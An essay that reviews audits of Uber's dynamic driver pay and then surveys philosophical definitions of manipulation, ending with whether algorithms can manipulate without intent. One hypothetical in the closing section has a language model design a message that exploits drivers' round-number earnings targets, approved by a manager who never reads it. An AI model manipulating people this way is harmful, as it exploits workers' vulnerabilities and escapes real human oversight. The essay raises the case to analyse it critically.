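European and British data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) used this right to audit Uber's pay without the company's cooperation. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps gig workers obtain their data, and analyzed more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers from 2016 to 2024.

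Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20% and then 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. It also stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid. Binns and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after it, adjusting for inflation. Hourly pay fell from £22.20 to £19.06 when they counted all the time drivers were available for work, and from £37.01 to £35.91 when they counted only the time spent driving to and carrying passengers, as Uber prefers. Most of the fall in the first measure therefore seems to come from longer unpaid waits. Of the 114 drivers with records throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

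Uber had said that its average cut was stable, and Binns and colleagues found that the driver's share, averaged across trips, did stay at 75 percent, although the median fell to 71. But Uber now took a larger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver gets £9 from a £10 fare and £24 from a £40 fare. She receives 90 percent of one and 60 percent of the other, an average of 75 percent, but only 66 percent of the £50 that passengers paid. Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount left for Uber from each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 to £11.70. The earlier figure covers much of the pandemic, and there was no usable data on Uber's cut for the year just before dynamic pricing because Uber's files had changed.

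Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing. Drivers with grievances may also have been more likely to volunteer for the study. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that Worker Info Exchange International is suing Uber in Amsterdam over dynamic pay, alleging that affected British drivers lost an average of £5,300 a year.

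The audit also tested whether pay had become harder to predict. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and used them to predict pay in later years. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023. They conclude that what drivers had learned about pay over the years may no longer have been much use.

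That conclusion is only partly convincing. A score of −54 is so low that it may reflect a change in how Uber recorded some variable, and a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on the same 2023 trips. More importantly, a model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay followed learnable patterns once dynamic pricing had been in place for a year. If Uber had mostly been fitting pay to individual drivers, a model based on trip features should have done worse. But distance and duration explain much of the variation in fares, so the model could score this well even if Uber adjusted pay by 5 or 10 percent for individual drivers. The audit therefore shows that Uber's commission varies, but doesn't settle whether Uber personalizes pay.

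Evidence from the United States comes from far fewer drivers. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by Len Sherman of Columbia Business School, who analyzed records of about 50,000 trips by three veteran drivers in Florida and Texas. In Uber's early years, the drivers kept 80 to 85 percent of what passengers paid. By 2026, Uber was taking more than half in many cities. Uber calculates its share differently, subtracting insurance and outside fees first.

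Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver over the same 60-mile route. Uber reported insurance and operating expenses ranging from $13.75 to $50 for these trips. The expenses were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver earned less, but did not vary with the time or day of the trip. Sellers concludes that the algorithm "is pricing workers." The reported expenses do look partly like whatever was left over after Uber paid the driver. But all 100 trips had the same driver, so they can't show that Uber would have paid another driver differently.

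### How drivers describe it

In *The human price of dynamic pay*, Tim Sharp of the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of unions, presents interviews with 11 platform workers. Mehmet, an Uber driver in London for almost nine years, used to go out aiming to earn a certain amount. Now, he says, he is "leaving it to fate." He gets about six seconds to accept each job and fears the app will send him less work if he refuses too many. Khurram, another London driver, says he works 12 hours a day instead of ten to make up for lower pay, and sleeps at least two hours less.

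Mehmet also had a heart attack after a slow day spent worrying about reaching his daily target. He links the heart attack to the stress of the job, but doctors diagnosed him with diabetes during the same hospital stay, and an interview can't establish the cause. The federation wants the government to end dynamic pay and presumably chose workers whose stories support that. Still, the interviews include details that trip data would not, such as arguments at home and the strain of making decisions every few seconds.

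Surveys reach more people, and Sharp cites one from 2025 in which British drivers and riders reported spending an average of ten hours a week logged on and waiting unpaid for work. This fits the audit's finding about waiting, but it relies on memory, and drivers sometimes misjudge their own figures. Dubal describes a California study of 55 drivers that put average earnings at $6.20 an hour after expenses and lost benefits. When the organizers showed the result to 65 drivers, none believed at first that they earned so little.

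### Which practices are established

The table shows how much outsiders know about each practice. Few reports identify who made a decision, so some entries in the third column are the most likely interpretation.

| Practice | Evidence | Who or what chose it | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings goal shown at log-off | Documented | Staff designed it; software filled in the sum | Unclear |
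| Next trip offered before the current one ends | Documented; Uber discussed it | Staff designed it; software picks the trips | Apparently |
| Badges | Documented | Staff | Unclear |
| Texts under women's names | Documented; Uber acknowledged tests | Local managers | Unclear |
| Lyft's loss-framed advice | Documented as a test | Staff and consultants | Lyft decided against it |
| Quests that differ between drivers | Reported by drivers who compared offers | Probably software, by an unknown rule | Quest continues; current differences unclear |
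| Fewer rides near a bonus | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| False surges | Alleged | Unknown | Unknown |
| Commission that varies by trip | Documented in drivers' data | Managers adopted it; software sets the amounts | Apparently |
| Pay fitted to a driver's habits | Inferred | Software, if it happens | Unknown |
| Six-second countdown | Reported by drivers | Staff | Yes, when Sharp's drivers spoke |

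The forward dispatch entry relies on a Columbia Business School notice about a Business Insider report on the feature, which cites another of Sherman's studies. Scheiber's other examples are nearly ten years old, and Uber has redesigned its app since. The banner about last week's earnings in Quest Goals suggests that the company still sees some use in reminding drivers of a number.

Even a well-documented practice may have had little effect. Suppose 100 drivers try to log off, see the message about $330, and 40 of them keep driving. If 35 would have kept driving anyway, because a good fare came up or the rain stopped, the message changed the behavior of only five. A reporter who interviewed all 40 could not tell which five they were, and the drivers might not know either. Uber could measure the message's effect by withholding it from a random half of its drivers.

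That experiment would still measure only extra driving. To learn whether the five were better off, Uber would also have to know what they earned on those trips after expenses, how tired they were, and whether they were glad the next day that they had kept driving.

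## Definitions that look at how the influence works

A critic of Uber who had all those facts about the five drivers would still have to show that the log-off message manipulated them. That depends on the definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, and most concern how an influence works, such as whether it deceives or pressures a person.

Philosophers test a definition of manipulation by looking for clear examples that it leaves out and innocent influences that it wrongly includes. One clear example that any definition must cover comes from Shakespeare's *Othello*. Iago poses as Othello's friend and uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince him that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful.

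Other cases are more doubtful. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that the evidence consists of intuitions, and that people elsewhere may not share the intuitions of philosophers in rich Western countries. Surveys could collect a wider range of opinions, but it isn't clear how much they would reveal if the concept takes some expertise to grasp. A counterexample is therefore convincing only to readers who share the intuition behind it.

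### Influence that bypasses reasoning

Cohen (2025) reports in *An Elusive Concept* that the most popular idea is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. The ideal example would be a film that flashed "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice and made the audience go and buy some. Subliminal advertising probably doesn't work nearly so well, but if it did, it would make people act without any thought.

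Taken literally, the definition of manipulation as "bypassing" a person's reasoning leaves out most of what people call manipulation. If a man makes his wife feel guilty about seeing her friends and she stays at home after thinking about what he said, he has not bypassed her reasoning.

If bypassing means any influence other than argument, it covers far too much. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes it will attract his date, not that she will reflect on why he is wearing it, yet few people would call him manipulative. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, adds that even speech depends on more than argument. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark, and the listener can tell which only from how the speaker says it. In Cohen's view, argument and other kinds of influence are so closely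 interwoven that we can't identify manipulation by the contrast between them.

Todd suggests two reasons why it seems innocent for a man to wear cologne on a date. Wearing it takes no special knowledge of the other person, and anyone who agrees to a date knows that people try to look and smell nice. Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on what the man knows and what his date expects, and neither is part of the idea of bypassing reason.

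### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) proposed a narrower definition, the hidden-influence account. On this view, manipulation is influence that the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second condition excludes influences that the target has overlooked but could easily notice, such as a large sign in a shop. A shopper can hear slow music played to make her linger, but she probably doesn't know what it is for.

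Iago fits this account well, because his scheme would fail as soon as Othello saw what he was doing. The account also covers some cases in which nobody says anything false. In research that Cohen describes, people who ask to go ahead of someone at a photocopier succeed more often if they give a reason, even if the reason is "because I have to make some copies." This is true, but it is also true of everyone else who wants to use the machine. The request presumably works because the other person doesn't notice that the reason is empty.

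Nagging is the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A child who asks for an ice cream over and over is hiding nothing. Guilt trips can be just as open. Suppose a mother tells her grown-up son not to worry about her because she is used to spending Christmas alone. He knows exactly what she is doing, but he visits her anyway. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) gives a public example, the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election. It showed a small child counting flower petals just before a nuclear explosion and suggested that Barry Goldwater might start a nuclear war. Viewers could hardly have missed that it was meant to frighten them.

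Some philosophers reply that the manipulator hides her intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real ones, while Gregory Whitfield holds that she need only be able to deny her real ones. Whitfield's version may cover the mother, who could insist that she really is used to it, but not the child, who wants an ice cream and says so.

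A defender could also accept the result and say that nagging is objectionable but isn't manipulation. This is consistent, since a theorist may use a word more strictly than other people do. But many people who use the word more loosely seem to know what they are talking about. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post that calls the covertness requirement too strict, cites a website design study whose title is a coherent complaint: "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it."

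Under the hidden-influence account, whether something is manipulative depends partly on the target. A marketing lecturer may recognize a pricing trick that her students miss, so the same price tag could manipulate them but not her. This seems acceptable, although it means that nobody can tell whether a price tag is manipulative by looking at the tag alone.

### Faulty beliefs and misplaced feelings

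Other definitions start from trickery. The political theorist Robert Goodin (1980) held that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the target would otherwise have wanted. But not every deception seems manipulative. Todd adapts a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends travelers to Minsk when they have asked for Pinsk. Todd supposes that the man gets a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk. The travelers have good reason to feel duped, but "manipulated" seems the wrong word. Cohen describes a man in a foul mood who tells a stranger that he has no clue where the market is, to avoid a conversation. He has lied to her, but he isn't interested in how her mind works and has no plans for her.

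People can also manipulate others by choosing the order in which they tell them true things. In another of Cohen's examples, someone reports a blunder to a listener who will immediately suspect a certain colleague. The speaker waits a few sentences before mentioning that somebody else was responsible. By then the listener is furious with the colleague, and the correction does not fully calm him down.

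Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, dealt with such cases by extending the idea of deception from beliefs to desires and emotions. He compared the three to levers, each of which has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation.
- Desires should match what she thinks she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should fit the facts and draw her attention to what matters.

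On this trickery account, acting manipulatively means trying to move someone's levers away from these settings. Iago does this to Othello's beliefs, feelings and attention. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Both statements are true, but Satan is trying to make Christ's desire for food stronger than his reasons warrant. In a more ordinary example, Jill is worried about losing her job. Her partner, Jack, brings up layoffs while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious.

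Noggle's account explains why the same technique can be innocent on one occasion and manipulative on another, which no list of forbidden techniques could do. On his account, a man who describes a famine to his friend in vivid detail is not manipulating her if his aim is for her to feel as sad about it as he thinks she should, even though he is appealing to her feelings. It becomes manipulation if he does it because sad people are more likely to lend him money.

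In a definition similar to Noggle's, Claudia Mills (1995) wrote that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Noggle objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. He repeats a story in which students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner paid attention only when Skinner stepped toward the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Like Noggle, Anne Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation in terms of faulty beliefs, desires and emotions, but she adds that the faults are typically, or in the circumstances probably, against the target's interests. If a woman knowingly exaggerates the dangers of smoking to get her brother to quit, Noggle would call this manipulation. Barnhill's condition makes the case less clear, because quitting is good for him.

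### Whose standard of fault

Suppose Smith makes Jones furious with a neighbor. Deciding whether the fury is a fault in Jones requires a standard for how angry he should be. That standard could come from the facts, from Jones or from Smith.

Noggle judged Smith by Smith's own view of how angry Jones ought to be, partly because of a parallel with lying. A person who says what she believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, and someone who stirs up anger he thinks unjustified is acting manipulatively even if the anger turns out to be justified. Noggle also thought that a rule against manipulation would be of little use unless people could tell when they were breaking it, and Smith knows what he thinks even if he doesn't know how angry Jones ought to be.

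Noggle's account has some awkward results. It implies that a sincere racist who stirs up fear of a minority is not manipulating anyone, since he thinks the fear is justified. The same goes for a sincere advertiser, and for a child who sulks because he believes that his wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle accepts these results and says that such people may be behaving badly in other ways. The philosopher Gillian Brock suggested the sincere advertiser to him as a counterexample, and it is a good one, because a salesman who gradually came to believe his own pitch would stop manipulating his customers even though nothing had changed for them.

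Others, including Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard. This works better in the racist's case, but an honest adviser with bad information could count as a manipulator. It also requires someone to judge how much anger a situation objectively calls for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this question. That seems right, since people tend to consider the influencer's beliefs when deciding whether to blame him, but the target's situation when feeling sorry for her.

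*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits Noggle's choice with avoiding difficult debates about autonomy, freedom and rationality. But his account is hard to apply to other people. An observer would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Noggle concluded that encouraging people to examine their own intentions would be better than setting up a system of punishment.

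Cohen's main objection is that people can manipulate others without causing any fault. In one of his examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money when the father already has a hand in his pocket and his children are watching. The father gives, acting on values he really holds. Cohen is sure that the beggar has manipulated him. But people who collect for charity also choose their moments, so a reader may see the beggar's timing as skill rather than manipulation.

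Cohen gives a more convincing example, in which Gabby does not mind whether she gets option A or option D, but Daphne would benefit greatly if Gabby took D. Daphne gives Gabby sensible arguments for B, waits until she is used to it, does the same for C, and then persuades her to take D. Gabby makes no mistake at any step and was content with D from the beginning, but she has followed a plan she knew nothing about. The hidden-influence account can explain why this seems manipulative, which is hard to do on the trickery account.

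### Pressure

Charm, nagging and emotional blackmail often involve no trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) considered such cases in discussing consent to medical treatment. In one of their examples, a physician makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the physician. Refusing would not have been overwhelmingly hard, but the physician's authority made it awkward and difficult.

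This suggests a scale on which rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts the most, and manipulation lies in between. The mother's remark about Christmas counts as manipulation on this scale, even though her son can see through it.

But people can manipulate others without pressuring them. In Cohen's example, a visitor asks whether Nicky is home, and someone answers that she is never home on Wednesdays. This is true, but today is not Wednesday, and the person answering knows that the visitor thinks it is. Most philosophers who discuss pressure would accept this example, because they claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

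Cohen also argues that the amount of pressure does not separate manipulation from coercion. A teenager may easily ignore a warning that he could be arrested, but be unable to resist a girl he adores who tells him he'd be really cool if he did it. Yet people associate the warning with coercion. The same words can also belong in different categories. Depending on the couple, "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" may be an honest statement of what is at stake, an attempt to apply pressure or an outright threat.

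Not all pressure short of coercion seems manipulative, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that she doesn't want them. He is pressuring her, and he may be very annoying, but he isn't manipulating her.

### One definition for trickery and pressure

Rudinow's (1978) account of manipulation covers both trickery and pressure. He suggested that a manipulator either deceives someone or plays on a supposed weakness. On this account, pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator directs it at something he thinks will make the target unable to resist. If the mother knows that her son can't bear to feel guilty but that guilt wouldn't bother his brother, her remark to her son is manipulative, while the same remark to his brother would only be a complaint.

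Rudinow's best-known case is harder to classify. Smith asks to stay at a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer turns him away because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later, the police bring him back and recommend that he stay overnight, and the officer admits him.

Smith has deceived the police, who think he may kill himself. He hasn't deceived the officer, because he told him exactly what he was going to do, but he has changed the situation so that the officer has little choice. Many people would say that Smith manipulated the officer too, but in 1996 Noggle preferred to call this maneuvering, comparing it to herding sheep as opposed to riding a horse.

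In 2020 Noggle proposed that manipulative trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, a view he restated in 2025 as the mistake account. Trickery leads someone to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Manipulative pressure leads someone to make a weak-willed, or akratic, choice, which goes against their own judgment of what would be best.

The child who wants an ice cream shows how this applies to pressure. Suppose his father thinks an ice cream before dinner is a bad idea, and still thinks so while paying for it. The nagging worked by making him act against his own judgment, so it is manipulation. If he decides instead that ten minutes of quiet are worth the price of an ice cream, he has made no mistake. The nagging only made refusing more unpleasant, and on the mistake account it did not work by manipulation. It seems strange for this to depend on what the father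 was thinking when he gave in, although the same is true of many judgments about why people act.

Cohen replies with a case in which a couple is discussing whether to go camping. One of them doesn't want to go. The other calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" and the children cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that disappointing them would now be worse than going. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, even though nobody has tricked the parent and agreeing to go is not weak-willed.

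If Noggle said that the partner only maneuvered the other parent, as Smith maneuvered the admitting officer, the mistake account would leave out many cases that people ordinarily call manipulation. The account was meant to unify such cases.

Another of Cohen's examples is harder to set aside in this way. A woman is dithering between two options, although everyone, including her, can see that one is better. Her friend, afraid that she will miss her chance, rushes and pesters her until she is anxious and irritated and finally shouts that she will take the better one. He has led her to the right choice by upsetting her, without changing her circumstances. Noggle might answer that her irritation was itself a faulty state, but it did not produce a faulty decision.

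Noggle writes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation that it remains to be seen whether his claim about weak-willed choices will convince people. The Journal of Practical Ethics' new content alert lists a debate between him and Cohen, with a paper and a reply from each.

### Interference with reasons

Another kind of definition depends on whether the influence helps or hinders people in responding to their reasons. Moti Gorin arrived at it through a case in which a manipulator uses only good arguments. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, collects the strongest arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself.

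James seems to have manipulated Jacques, though he neither bypassed nor impaired his reasoning. In fact, he relied on Jacques to reason well. Gorin concluded that manipulation is influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons." In the version that Cohen discusses, A manipulates B if A deliberately gets B to do something, without coercion, and one of these is true:

1. A believes that B doesn't have sufficient reason to do it.
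2. A believes that B does have sufficient reason, but that isn't what motivates A.
3. B's sufficient reason does motivate A, but A deliberately gets B to act for some other reason.
4. A uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music.

James meets condition 1 or 2, depending on whether he thinks that Jacques has sufficient reason to die. (Michael Klenk has built a separate definition, the indifference account, on an idea close to condition 2.)

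For several of these conditions, Cohen finds cases that meet the condition but aren't manipulative. A friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder meets condition 4, because it encourages her without giving her any reason to be encouraged. A teacher may have to give beginners a simplified, partly false explanation so that they can understand the correct one later, a practice Cohen illustrates with an example from the medieval philosopher Maimonides. The teacher knows the explanation is a poor reason for what the students come to believe, but he isn't manipulating them.

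Motives are also a less reliable guide than the case of James suggests. In another of Cohen's examples, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people there who could help her career, but he also hopes she will bring a friend of hers whom he likes. Cohen sees no manipulation here, because David gave an honest answer to an honest question. Cohen then changes the story so that David approaches Dina first, knowing that she is attracted to him, and gives her the same information, which does look like manipulation. David's motive and words are the same in both versions, so a definition based only on these cannot be used to distinguish them.

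Cohen's next case is less persuasive. Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice and intends to follow it himself. He knows that she has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plans. Cohen says this is manipulation and that Gorin's third condition misses it. Gorin could reply that the flat voice falls under the fourth condition. But a condition broad enough to include a flat voice will also include a pat on the shoulder.

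Massimo Renzo (2025) avoids some of these problems by defining manipulation as intentional interference with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons. The manipulator aims to make her either not do what she has reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Under this definition, the pat on the shoulder isn't manipulation because it doesn't interfere with such efforts. Michael doesn't seem to manipulate Rachel either, since he helps her respond to a good reason. Cohen would disagree, but he isn't obviously right.

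Because Renzo's definition refers to the wrong reason, it can cover cases where somebody manipulates a person for her own good. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her brother makes her feel guilty about how much their parents would worry. She has every reason to stay away, and she does, but out of guilt and not because her partner is dangerous. Renzo could therefore say that her brother manipulated her, even though many people would forgive him.

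The main difficulty is deciding which reasons count. If Jacques's reasons depend on his own beliefs, James has helped him respond to them. If they depend on the facts, and a life without God can be meaningful, James has led him to kill himself for no good reason. Moral and prudential reasons may also conflict. A woman who talks her elderly father into giving his savings to famine relief may be leading him toward his moral reasons and away from his prudential ones. Under this definition, the same conversation can count as manipulation or not, depending on which kind of reason is used.

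### Doing without a strict definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Felicia Ackerman (1995) argued that manipulation is connected with deception, pressure, shrewdness and several other features, none of which is either necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into a cluster concept, in which cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. What holds the cluster together is a metaphor. According to Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, the essence of manipulation is treating people as if they were machines. An influence fits the metaphor better the more it has of the following features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

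- The influencer intends to operate the person like a machine.
- The influence works by getting into her head.
- It exploits her psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
- It has effects that she doesn't want.
- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

Iago's scheme has all six features. The man who sends drivers to Minsk hides the truth from them and leads them where they don't want to go, but he hardly intrudes on their thinking. The man with the cologne may want to intrude on his date's thinking, but he does nothing she wouldn't expect. These verdicts match the intuitions that conflicted with the stricter definitions, as expected, since Cohen had those intuitions in mind when he drew up the features.

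The cluster account has no rule for combining the features. Two people could agree on every fact about the mother's remark and still disagree about whether it was manipulative, because one cares most about transparency and the other about vulnerability. Cardiff University's blog post gives a practical objection to such lists, which is that a designer who tries to satisfy one item may make another worse. For example, telling people everything about an influence might remove the secrecy but do them more harm.

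Jongepier and Klenk offer a partial defense by adapting a comparison from the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell. Nobody can say exactly where hills end and mountains begin, but geologists still study mountains. This is a fair point about studying manipulation, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a particular case counts as manipulation.

If manipulation is a cluster, there may also be no single reason why it is wrong. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is not wrong in itself, because none of deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy is present in every case. Given the disagreement about definitions, Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that made someone complain of manipulation and asking whether influence of that kind is objectionable.

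Cass Sunstein, a law professor, is also skeptical that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept, but he thinks the law can do without one. In an earlier working definition that Cohen quotes, Sunstein called an influence manipulative insofar as it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate. In 2025 he proposed a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition is enough as long as it picks out the forms that governments should regulate. He also discusses "sludge," which means deliberately making something harder than necessary so that fewer people will do it, as when a gym lets people join online but makes them cancel by letter.

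Cohen argues that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's formula has no fixed meaning and that social conventions determine how much reflection is enough. This is a serious objection to the formula as a theory of manipulation. It is less serious for a law, because courts already apply vague standards such as "reasonable care" and make them more precise case by case. But a law that prohibits only certain forms of manipulation need not cover the mother and the beggar, so even if it succeeded, it wouldn't show what they have in common with Iago.

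### What each account needs to know

The choice of definition also determines what an investigator would have to find out.

| Account | Facts needed |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether the person knows how the influence works, and how easily she could find out |
| Trickery | Which beliefs, desires or emotions the influencer tried to change, and whether the change was for the worse by the chosen standard |
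| Pressure | What it would cost her to refuse, and how hard she would find it |
| Mistake | Whether the influence worked through a faulty mental state or a choice against her own judgment |
| Interference with reasons | What reasons she had, which of them she acted on, and whether the influencer meant to interfere |
| Cluster | Most of the above, and what people normally expect in that situation |

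Awareness is probably the easiest of these to check. If asked, the son who drove home for Christmas would say he knew what his mother was doing. It would be harder to find out whether he went against his better judgment, because by then he may have persuaded himself that he wanted to go all along. Judging whether he acted on good reasons would also require knowing how lonely his mother really was. Seeing him arrive wouldn't be enough to answer any of these questions.

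## Manipulation by a system that has no intention to manipulate

Iago planned what he did to Othello, and the mother who mentioned Christmas chose her words, but perhaps no person chose the message about $200. A company can give its software a list of messages and have it test which ones keep drivers on the road. Most people would blame a manager who picked the message about $200 to exploit tired drivers. If the software selects the same message, drivers get the same treatment, but nobody chose it for that reason.

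Philosophers disagree about what to call this. If manipulation requires no intent, the software manipulates drivers. Otherwise, it is doing something else, or manipulating only in a looser sense. Whoever deployed the software may also be at fault for not taking enough care.

### One message with three histories

Three versions of the case help separate these answers. In each, a driver who tries to log off sees that she is $10 short of $200.

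In one version, a bandit algorithm selects the message. Bandit algorithms try several options and increasingly favor whichever has worked best. Suppose this one chooses among three messages and records how many drivers make another trip after seeing each. The share is 20 percent for a plain goodbye, 26 percent for a note that demand near the airport is high, and 31 percent for the distance to a round number. The algorithm shows the most successful message 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so about 93 percent of drivers see the round number. It stores only counts of drivers and trips, and it does not use the meaning of the messages.

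In another version, the company asks a language model to increase evening trips. The model writes "drivers near a target keep driving" in its plan and bases its message on that.

In the last version, the model produces the same plan and message, and a manager approves them along with 40 other designs without reading any of them.

### How much a manipulator must intend

Even people may manipulate others without consciously intending to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marcia Baron (2014) argued that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do what she wants and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not know she has this aim. The philosopher Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, who buys extravagant presents for relatives she feels neglect her. The presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan isn't conscious of any such purpose.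 Anyone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan is manipulative, but would probably also have to deny that small children can be manipulative.

These arguments don't obviously extend to the bandit. Joan has feelings about her relatives, even if she doesn't understand them, but the bandit has none. On Baron's view, a reckless manager could be a manipulator. But recklessness normally means taking a risk that one is aware of, and the view hardly applies to an algorithm that stores a few counts and is not aware of any risk to drivers.

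Someone who thinks manipulation requires intent can therefore say that the bandit algorithm manipulates nobody. That isn't absurd, since an icy road can send a driver into a ditch without tricking her. But a company could then escape the charge of manipulation by deliberately not finding out how its software gets results. Anyone who holds this view needs another way to criticize that company.

### Explaining a message by its effects

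In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a Cardiff University blog post based on their earlier work, Jessica Pepp and three other philosophers argue that manipulation needs no intent. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to find videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm learns to show people far-right videos calling for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns, which the engineer did not expect. Some viewers sympathize with the videos and others find them repulsive, but both groups keep watching.

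If the requirement of intent were dropped and nothing else changed, people who have done nothing would count as manipulators. In another example from Pepp and colleagues, Daniel has been sober for three months when he sees someone who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and he suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add the condition that the tendency to influence people in this way must partly explain why the feature or behavior is there. This excludes the stranger, whose appearance isn't explained by its effect on Daniel. It still covers the algorithm, which shows the videos because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to.

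By this test, the bandit's message can become manipulative over time. At first, the algorithm shows the round number at random, so the message's effect on drivers does not explain why it appears. Later, the algorithm shows the same message because it worked, though a driver who saw it both times would notice no difference.

Why the bandit selected the message is less clear. The bandit would have dropped the round number if news about the airport had produced more trips. Pepp and colleagues' account requires that the message was selected partly because it bypassed drivers' reasoning, and a critic could reply that the number of trips fully explains the selection.

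Sven Nyholm takes a middle position in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). Like Baron, he treats manipulativeness as a vice, and he thinks no current technology has the kind of agency that would let us hold it responsible. But in his view, technology can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way, or be part of a human-machine team that manipulates people. He mentions the techniques that companies like Uber use to nudge workers as possible examples.

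"Manipulation-like" seems a fair description of the bandit, but it does little to help a driver judge whether she has a complaint. It is more useful to treat the bandit as part of a team, because the team's human members set the goal, monitor the results and decide whether to continue. This is harder to justify if none of them knows that the message exists.

### From careless to indifferent

Michael Klenk's indifference account avoids the question of what the bandit selected the message for. Instead of asking what a manipulator is trying to do to someone's mind, it asks what is missing from the choice of method. Klenk first applied the idea in 2020 to the algorithms that arrange social media feeds. In Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), a person manipulates someone if both of these are true:

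1. She aims to get the other person to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. She disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the other person may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk called this "careless" influence. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, he called it "negligent" and compared manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. A liar pays attention to the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Similarly, Klenk's manipulator need not want her target to reason badly. She will use good reasons, bad reasons or none, depending on what works.

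In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaced "careless" with "indifferent" because "careless" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care. Iago, for example, took a lot of trouble over the handkerchief but made no effort to show Othello what Othello had reason to believe.

The 2024 version also relies less on the manipulator's state of mind. An influence is manipulative if it serves some goal and its method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons. That goal can be a system's function or a person's intention. As Klenk writes in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), YouTube's recommendations are not accidental, even if nobody intends a particular one, because the system optimizes for the time people spend on the site. The bandit fits this description well because it serves the goal of more trips,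 and drivers' reasons play no part in how it chooses.

In Klenk's sense, a method reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do what her reasons support, and to do it because she recognizes those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion. A photograph of a wrecked car, for example, might help an exhausted driver see why she should go home. How close she is to earning $200 normally has no bearing on whether she should take another trip, though it might if she needed exactly $200 for tomorrow's rent.

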